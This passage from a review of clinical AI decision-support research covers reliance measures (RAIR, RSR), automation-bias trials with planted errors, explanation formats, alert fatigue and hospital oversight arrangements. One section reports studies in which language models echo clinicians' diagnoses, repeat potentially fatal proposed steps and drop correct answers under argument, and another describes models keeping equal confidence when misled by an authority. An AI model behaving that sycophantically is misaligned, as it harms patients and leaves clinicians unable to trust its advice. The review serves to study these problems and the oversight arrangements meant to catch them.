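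In the first experiment with these measures, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR 71.9%. These rates add up to 101.5%, which means that participants kept their own answer about 70% of the time whether the advice was right or wrong. The high RSR therefore seems to reflect a general reluctance to change answers, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words that influenced it, the rates were 38.9% and 69.5%, a slightly better sum of about 108%.

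The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes RAIR and RSR as one of three main approaches and finds little research on whether any of the three is valid across fields. RAIR and RSR also don't count it as a success when a clinician finds the right answer after both she and the tool were wrong at first.

### Physicians with cited answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to CORA, a retrieval-augmented language model that draws on dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

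Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The losses would cancel out the gains only if each new error did nearly five times as much harm as each correction prevented.

The published counts are enough to sort all 736 decisions by who was right at the start:

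| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician first wrong | 171 | 44 |

When physicians were wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3%. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6%. The two rates would sum to 100% if physicians switched equally often whether the tool was right or wrong. They sum to 129%, so physicians could partly tell good advice from bad, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the 48 cases.

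Calculations from the same table show that the tool itself was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), more often than the physicians it assisted.

### From the two rates to the team's accuracy

RAIR and RSR can be combined with the shares of agreement and disagreement to estimate how accurate the clinician and the tool are together. Each case belongs to one of the four cells in the table. If both are right at first, assume that the final answer is right. If both are wrong, assume that it stays wrong. When only the tool is right, the clinician ends up right at the rate RAIR, and when only she is right, at the rate RSR. So:

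Team accuracy = share both right + (share only tool right × RAIR) + (share only clinician right × RSR)

For Chanda and colleagues' physicians, this is 64.3% + (23.2% × 0.643) + (6.5% × 0.646), or 83.4%, which is 473 + 110 + 31 = 614 cases. The observed number was 608, because physicians dropped six right answers that the tool agreed with. The study of middle-ear diseases had a larger loss of the same kind.

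A vendor that reports only average accuracy has a reason to make its tool more persuasive, even if doctors then catch far fewer of its mistakes. In this study, only the tool was right in 171 cases and only the physician in 48, so under the formula one point of RAIR adds as much to average accuracy as about three and a half points of RSR. A new display that raised RAIR by 10 points and cut RSR by 30 would therefore slightly improve the average.

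### Citations that appear to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then divided the disagreements according to whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support were much more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. When they saw support for a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

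It was still sensible for the physicians to take the citations seriously. When they disagreed with the tool but saw support for its answer, the tool was right in 121 of 144 cases. By switching to its answer, they gained 93 right answers and lost 15. But the citations hardly helped them recognize the 23 wrong answers. They switched 77% of the time when the tool was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, and with so few wrong answers, that difference could be due to chance.

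Chanda and colleagues suspect that many of these passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in many genuine quotations.

It is less certain whether perceived support caused the physicians to defer. The physicians rated the support themselves, and the researchers did not assign it at random. Each physician gave her ratings after seeing the tool's answer and just before making her final decision. If she was already inclined to switch, that may have led her to rate the passage as more supportive. Hard questions could also have made physicians less sure of themselves and more willing to see support. To settle this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers attach supporting, merely relevant or contradictory passages to right and wrong answers.

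The figures for resistance also come from only 48 decisions, about one per physician. The 95% interval is 17.2% to 52.6% for the RSR of 34.8%, and 79.2% to 100% for the RSR of 92.0%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The study also had no group that looked at each question twice without the tool, so some of the overall gain could have come from reconsidering. This effect appears to have been small. Physicians made all 110 corrections in cases where the tool was right, and corrected none of the 44 where their first answer and the tool's suggestion were both wrong. This evidence is weak, though, because a wrong suggestion may have discouraged them from finding the right answer.

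### Experiments with planted errors

A good tool makes few mistakes, so a study that relies on naturally occurring ones will collect few cases. Researchers can collect more by deliberately adding wrong suggestions.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated the following shares of mammograms correctly:

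| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review, points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. So the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it will mislead them in practice. Without readings made before the radiologists saw the suggestions, it is also impossible to tell which errors the suggestions caused and which the radiologists would have made anyway.

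Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, prepared two versions of each of 15 written breast-imaging cases, one with a right AI risk estimate and one with a wrong one. Half the residents saw each version, so right and wrong advice could be compared on the same cases. Residents in their first three years made correct management decisions 77.3% of the time with right advice and 45.3% with wrong advice. For cancers, the figures were 92.0% and 48.0%. Residents in their last two years were correct about 90% of the time with either kind of advice.

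The mammography results give reason to doubt that two or so years of extra training protects residents this well against wrong estimates. Each group had only ten residents, who read descriptions instead of images. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who understood the description may have found them easy to reject.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was presented as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The review also covers an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. RSR can include this kind of error only if researchers treat the absence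 of a prompt as a suggestion that nothing is wrong.

#### A biased model with explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had made systematically biased. About half also saw explanations based on the chest X-ray.

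Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could be due to chance. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm. The explanations could have exposed the bias, since they were meant to show what the model relied on. But they were image explanations, so the result may not apply to a rule trace or a list of patient data.

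#### Physicians trained to use AI

Teaching clinicians how these tools fail might help them resist bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to have access to the original recommendations and 22 to have access to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

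Three blinded physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given the original advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice included errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

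These averages understate how much accuracy fell in the faulty cases, because half of the second group's cases had good advice. If both groups did equally well with good advice, a rough calculation from unadjusted figures puts the second group's first-choice accuracy in the faulty cases at only about 62%, since the average of 90.5% and 62% is about 76%. Also, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

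The trial doesn't show that training fails, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. As Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group, so nobody knows whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference between the two groups may reflect help that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. The trial does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians from planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later randomised trial, tested whether warning cues could help.

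### When explanations helped

Unlike Jabbour and colleagues' trial, some studies have found that explanations improve decisions, and their designs help explain the difference. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it included only cases in which the advice was right, so any explanation that persuaded people to follow the advice would improve their accuracy. This design measures something close to RAIR and can't detect a fall in RSR.

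Studies that included wrong advice have mostly found that explanations help people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, explanations raised RAIR and left RSR about the same. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

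#### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which randomised 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

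Their results on wrong diagnoses don't fully support this. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct:

| Output | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

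Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who received hardly any explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong, which means many of them can't have been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis.

Some of the benefit probably came from the model, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. They argue that this also removes the cases in which support made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The experiment is a good reason for a hospital to choose this format for this model, but much weaker evidence that radiologists can use the reasoning to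 find mistakes.

Clinicians deferred most when shown the ranked list, which is more troubling because US device law treats a list as leaving more of the decision to the clinician than a single answer does. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities can look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. The comparison is imperfect because the model's first choice was wrong for seven cases in the list format and for four or five in the other two formats, and some of those wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting than others.

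#### Explanations a clinician can check

In Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, eight sleep specialists marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings. They worked alone, with an AI that gave only its results, and with an AI that also showed its confidence and the signals behind each detection. The AI that showed this extra information worked best as a check after specialists had finished their own scoring. Used this way, it improved the detection of individual awakenings by a median of about 30% over the AI that gave only its results.

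The result may be due to the specialist having already formed her own view and being able to compare each explanation with a few seconds of recording. Sánchez suggests more generally that AI helps most when a clinician can check its output easily, as with a flagged spot on a scan, and least when checking means working through the whole diagnosis again. This hypothesis would also explain the weak effect of written reasoning. The sleep study was small, the checking took extra time, and most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start. Kraft and colleagues also measured success against the clinical standard used to train the AI, which favoured the AI's answers.

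Even an explanation tied to the image doesn't always add much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but this further gain was not significant.

Kraft and colleagues cite research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that junior residents were the most easily misled. Together, these findings suggest that explanations affect juniors most, whether the explanations are good or bad but convincing. A hospital should report results for juniors separately, because an average over all staff could hide both the benefit and the harm.

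### Running a test in one hospital

RAIR and RSR depend on the tool, the display and the doctors, so a hospital can't take its own rates from these studies, but it can measure them with past cases. For example, 20 doctors could each review 30 cases in which an antibiotic tool recommends either a standard or an extended-spectrum drug, with the tool's advice right for 20 patients and wrong for 10.

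A panel should first settle the right answers by deciding what a careful doctor would have prescribed with the information available at the time. Later culture results can inform the panel but shouldn't decide the matter alone, because even if the tool correctly estimates a 4% risk of resistance, about 4 in 100 such patients will have a resistant infection.

**The doctor records a first answer** after reading the case and before the tool displays anything. Without this step, the hospital can't calculate either rate. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to an answer they have already given, and that many real workflows don't ask for one. If doctors normally see the suggestion at once, the hospital could also run some cases that way. As in the breast-imaging study, half the doctors would see right advice for a given patient and half would see wrong advice. Comparing the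 two groups would show how much less accurate doctors are with wrong advice than with right advice in the usual workflow.

The wrong suggestions in the test should be realistic, and the tool's own past errors are the best source. If there are too few, the panel can plant errors of the kinds it expects, such as a recommendation that ignores a hospital stay abroad because nobody recorded it. The screen should show the reasons the tool would give. In a few of the wrong cases, a high-risk patient should need a broad-spectrum drug and no prompt should appear.

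The hospital can also test whether doctors read the reasons given for advice by attaching faulty reasons to correct advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* created such explanations by shuffling which patient facts were matched with which contributions to the dose. Experts then removed any that happened to be plausible. If doctors accept the advice just as often with shuffled reasons as with the original ones, the reasons probably don't inform their decisions.

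**Collect enough cases of each kind.** Only some cases count towards each rate. If doctors are right at first in 70% of cases, the test would produce roughly these numbers:

| Advice | Cases per doctor | Cases that count | Total from 20 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 6 in which she was first wrong | 120 for RAIR |
| Wrong | 10 | 7 in which she was first right | 140 for RSR |

With 140 decisions, an RSR of 65% would have a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points, or somewhat more because decisions by the same doctor are similar. Chanda and colleagues had more than twice as many physicians but relied on errors the tool happened to make, and their margin was about ±14 points.

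Comparing two displays takes far more data. To reliably detect a rise in RSR from 65% to 75%, the hospital would need about 330 of these decisions for each display, or about 47 doctors making seven each. Most hospitals would have to share the work with others. A test with 20 doctors can show that they are missing most of the tool's mistakes, but it is too small to show reliably which of two similar displays is better.

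The test itself can change how doctors respond to suggestions. One wrong suggestion in three is many more than they should meet in practice, so they may become suspicious and seem better at resisting bad advice than they are. Or they may take less care because no patient is at risk. Mixing right and wrong suggestions in random order and giving no feedback until the end will limit the suspicion. In a few cases, the hospital can also ask for a second answer without showing any advice, to measure how often doctors change their minds anyway. Afterwards, it should tell them which suggestions were wrong so that they don't apply the planted errors to real patients.

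The hospital then has to adjust the results for routine care, where wrong advice is much less common than in the test. Suppose it finds a RAIR of 65% and an RSR of 50%. Suppose also that in routine care, the doctor and the tool are both right for 80% of patients, only the tool is right for 10%, only the doctor is right for 4%, and both are wrong for 6%. If the test rates hold in routine care, team accuracy is 80 + 6.5 + 2, or 88.5%, compared with 84% for doctors alone.

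Per 1,000 patients, the tool would lead doctors to correct 65 wrong decisions and abandon 20 right ones. The 20 new errors may do more harm than the 65 corrections prevent. If most of the corrections spare patients a broad antibiotic they didn't need, and most of the new errors leave a resistant infection untreated, the committee could reasonably reject the tool even though it raises average accuracy.

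## Organising the review so that it can change the decision

A hospital whose doctors accept half of a tool's wrong suggestions may not have to give up the tool. The same doctors may catch more errors if they have more time, see the suggestion at a different moment or can ask a colleague. Meaningful oversight depends on their knowledge, time, authority and practical ability to intervene, and a hospital can influence all four. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a framework by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) for building these conditions into every stage of a tool's use, from procurement to decommissioning.

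### From four conditions to arrangements

For each condition, a hospital committee can decide what to provide and how to check that it works. For the antibiotic tool, the result might look like this:

| Condition | What the hospital provides | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short session on the tool's inputs, its untested patient groups and its real past errors, repeated after major updates | Doctors review five past cases and say which relevant facts the tool lacked |
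| Time | Minutes for review in the rota, and a limit on suggestions per shift | Someone times a careful check of ten cases and compares it with the time doctors actually spend |
| Authority | A written rule that any doctor may override, and a senior colleague to call | Junior doctors describe, in confidence, the last time they disagreed with the tool |
| Ability to intervene | A way to change or cancel an order until the patient receives the drug | A tester cancels a dummy order and sees whether the pharmacy stops it |

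The checks test what doctors can do, because a training certificate or a policy document shows only what the hospital intended. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, for example, physicians were still misled by planted errors after 20 hours of training.

One missing condition can make the other three useless. A doctor may know the tool's weaknesses, have time to check and be free to disagree, but her review can't change the first dose if the nurse has already given it. In other cases, the cancel button works but the consultant expects juniors to follow the tool.

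The power to switch off the whole tool is separate from the power to refuse one suggestion. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends that oversight staff have the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate a system. A ward doctor who notices at night that the tool is reading every patient's weight as zero needs to know whom to call. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says that clinicians must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. This is hard if they have stopped estimating the risk of resistance themselves.

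Hospitals also have to say who reviews the suggestions. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that they specify the responsible person, when she reviews, what information she has and how she documents her review. Otherwise, two doctors may receive a suggestion at a shift change and each assume that the other has checked it.

### A time budget for forty suggestions

Time is the most expensive condition to meet. Suppose a doctor works a ten-hour shift, and her patients, notes, calls and breaks take nine and a quarter hours. The hospital's tools give her 40 suggestions. Checking one properly takes three minutes, because she has to open the record, look at recent results and sometimes ask the patient a question. She needs 120 minutes and has 45, so something must give:

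| Change | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything faster | 67 seconds per suggestion | She can read the suggestion but rarely look for a missing fact |
| Check properly until time runs out | 15 suggestions checked | 25 get no real review |
| Show fewer suggestions | 15 instead of 40 | Patients lose any benefit from the other 25 |
| Add staff time | 75 more minutes per doctor | For eight doctors, a whole extra ten-hour shift |
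| Sort by possible harm | 10 checks of three minutes and 30 of half a minute | Doctors will miss more errors among the 30 |

If the hospital chooses none of these options, doctors will probably read faster without anyone having decided that this is safe. Sorting suggestions by possible harm seems the best start, since a wrong suggestion to repeat a blood test matters less than a wrong suggestion to withhold an antibiotic. However, a committee has to do the sorting in advance, because a doctor who must first work out which suggestions are dangerous will use much of the review time doing so.

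Doctors would have more time for the review if a tool saved them time elsewhere, for instance by sparing them a search through a guideline. A hospital should measure that saving before relying on it.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that clinicians develop from receiving many low-value alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where pop-up alerts appeared 53,106 times a month in inpatient care and took about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than five seconds per alert, which is too little time to check a record.

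*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. At one medical centre it describes, each admission produced an average of 48 alerts. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. The centre withdrew the system, and its redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, to about 12 per admission. If the redesign kept all four important alerts, about one in three now matters, compared with one in twelve before.

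False alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss true alarms, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British survey in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated themselves only once, so the survey can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

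Doctors may override an alert for good reasons, not only out of fatigue. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These are reasonable steps to take before changing a drug, if the doctors took them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also warns that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a justified decision.

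Most of these figures come from simple rule-based alerts, but the same problem arises with AI suggestions, except that doctors may accept them unread as well as dismiss them. A doctor who has stopped reading will use whichever click is quicker, which usually dismisses a pop-up but may accept a pre-filled order. Too many suggestions can therefore lead to mass overriding or automation bias, depending on how the screen is designed.

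Hospitals can remove some repeated alerts without losing information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert made an override more likely, perhaps partly because many patients were already taking the drug without trouble. It suggests letting doctors "snooze" such an alert for a year. A year would be far too long for the antibiotic tool. It would be better to repeat a suggestion only when new data, such as a culture result, have changed the estimate.

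### Whose view comes first

A review can show the doctor the tool's suggestion before or after she forms her own view. If she sees it first, she may consider diagnoses she would have missed, and she doesn't do the same work twice. If she writes down her own view first, she can compare it with the suggestion, as in QMR's critique of a doctor's diagnosis, and the hospital can tell whether the advice changed her mind.

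*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 US physicians. Each had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. One group of 27 consulted the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as Google or a medical reference site, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which was meant to give its own analysis, compare it with theirs and criticise both. Blinded physicians scored the final answers for diagnosis, supporting and opposing evidence, and next steps.

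The average score was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. The difference of 3.0 points could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They also took less time per case, 631 seconds rather than 688, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources. That baseline comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who later saw the AI, not from a separate control group, so some of their improvement could come from taking a second look.

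The trial doesn't establish that the AI should go first in a clinic. The AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians it assisted, so anything that made them defer to it would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not measure how often each group resisted wrong advice. Seeing the AI second didn't fully protect physicians either, since scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

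Whether the doctor records her own view before seeing the system's suggestions can depend on the decision. She should record it first, even in one line, when a wrong suggestion could do serious harm. When she would otherwise have few ideas, such as with an unusual rash, seeing a list early may help her more than it misleads her.

### How a clinician's view steers a language model

Letting the doctor go first can make the tool's opinion less independent. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. When they later checked 58 of its outputs, its list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had been given the physician's answers, compared with 3% where it had not been given any.

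Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs without the clinician's input and 93.5% with it. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

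When the clinician's list came from an expert and contained the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of this increase came from simply repeating the list. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Reviewers had rated some of the clinician's proposed steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once in 20 runs.

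A model that is hard to argue out of a correct answer may also be hard to argue out of a wrong one. When the researchers argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time, while GPT-5 with reasoning switched on did so about 6% to 7% of the time. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the researchers argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer in only about 27% of runs. Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

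It matters whether the tool steers the doctor, because agreement between them is reassuring only if the doctor's choice is independent of the tool's. Suppose a doctor and a tool each choose between a standard and a broad antibiotic for 100 patients, and each is right 80% of the time.

| | They agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent opinions | 68 patients | 4 (6%) |
| Tool copies the doctor in half of the cases | 84 patients | 12 (14%) |

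Without a tool, the doctor is wrong 20% of the time. When a tool that reaches its answer independently agrees with her, the chance that she is wrong falls to 6%. A tool that often copies her answer agrees with her more often, but its agreement lowers that chance only to 14%.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use easily swayed models get the model's answer before entering their own reasoning. This keeps the doctor's reasoning out of the model's input, but she sees its answer before she has recorded her own. A hospital could keep both judgments independent by running the model on the record alone, hiding the result until the doctor has saved her view, and then displaying the two together. Notes already in the record, such as "probable viral infection", can still steer the model.

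If the doctor does share her view, she should also share her doubts. When Lopez and colleagues added wording such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", GPT-5 recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading input and still benefited from expert input. However, the wording did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

### Advice during the consultation or after it

Advice given during a consultation can change what the doctor asks and examines, while advice given later may come after the patient has left. But a screen that changes while the patient is talking can distract the doctor and gives her no clear moment to settle on her own view.

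*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested giving doctors advice during the consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, a tool listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses.

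The doctors' diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the tool and 74.6% with it, an adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). The improvement in their first choice alone was smaller and could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit came from the harder cases, and doctors did slightly worse with the tool on the easiest quarter.

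The researchers also ran the tool in the background of the unassisted consultations without displaying its output, which shows how often doctors make the tool's mistakes on their own. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations with the tool (57%) and 19 of 47 without it (40%). So a hospital that counted all 29 matches as automation bias would exaggerate the problem. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study can't establish that seeing wrong suggestions led doctors to adopt them.

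The gains may be smaller in real clinics. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from consulting any other resource, and the paper lists an affiliation with Medsys AI, which makes the tool. Consultations also took 35 seconds longer on average, which would add 23 minutes to a day of 40 patients.

No group received the same advice after the consultation, so the study doesn't settle which timing is better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. A reasonable compromise would be to show suggested questions and examinations during the consultation, but hold back the list of diagnoses until the doctor has entered her own diagnosis. The questions could still hint at the tool's diagnosis,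 but the doctor would get them while the patient is still there to answer.

### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, hospitals that require a reason for every override can limit the requirement to high-severity alerts, an approach that single-site studies have shown to be feasible.

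It is sometimes worth recording why a clinician accepted the AI's output, as well as why they rejected it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a mammogram reading after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, while others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. Only the first reason shows that the resident looked at the image again. When residents changed their confidence but not their reading, the main reason was trust in the AI.

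If the doctor has recorded her view, the software can ask for a reason only when she changes it or rejects a suggestion that could prevent serious harm. The question should be specific, such as "Which fact in the record changed your mind?" A menu is faster, but doctors can easily answer it without thinking. If a doctor chooses "will review chart", the hospital can at least check whether she opened the chart afterwards.

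### Warning cues and confidence signals

A signal that marks doubtful suggestions could help doctors decide where to spend their limited time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal with 72 physicians with AI training. Each evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors inserted deliberately. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation.

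Three language models from different families produced the rating. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher in the group with the cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is good evidence that a change to the display can improve physicians' reasoning when some of the advice is wrong. But the interval includes a gain too small to matter much, and the trial tested the two cues only together. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians resisted errors better or made better use of good advice. Researchers had inserted errors into half of the recommendations, far more than a hospital should tolerate. Other models may detect an inserted error more easily than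 one they would have made themselves.

The value of a signal depends on how many errors it marks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and the software marks 100 in red:

| | Errors among the 100 red | Errors among the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful signal | 35 (35%) | 15 (1.7%) |
| Weak signal | 10 (10%) | 40 (4.4%) |

With the useful signal, a doctor who sees 40 suggestions would have about four red ones and could check those properly in 12 minutes. The weak signal makes the unmarked suggestions look safer than average when they are hardly any safer, so a hospital should ask the vendor how many errors carry no warning.

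A model's stated confidence may be a poor basis for the colour. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, models reported similar confidence in their right and wrong answers when a misleading hint appeared to come from an authority.

Another option is to hide doubtful suggestions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI alone outperformed most of them, but AI assistance brought no average improvement because they gave its output too little weight. AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, while uncertain AI output made performance worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes that AI read the cases in which it is confident and that clinicians see its advice on the rest only when they are unsure. The first half of this proposal is delegation and so requires stronger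 evidence, but a hospital could adopt the second half without the first.

### A second reader for disagreements

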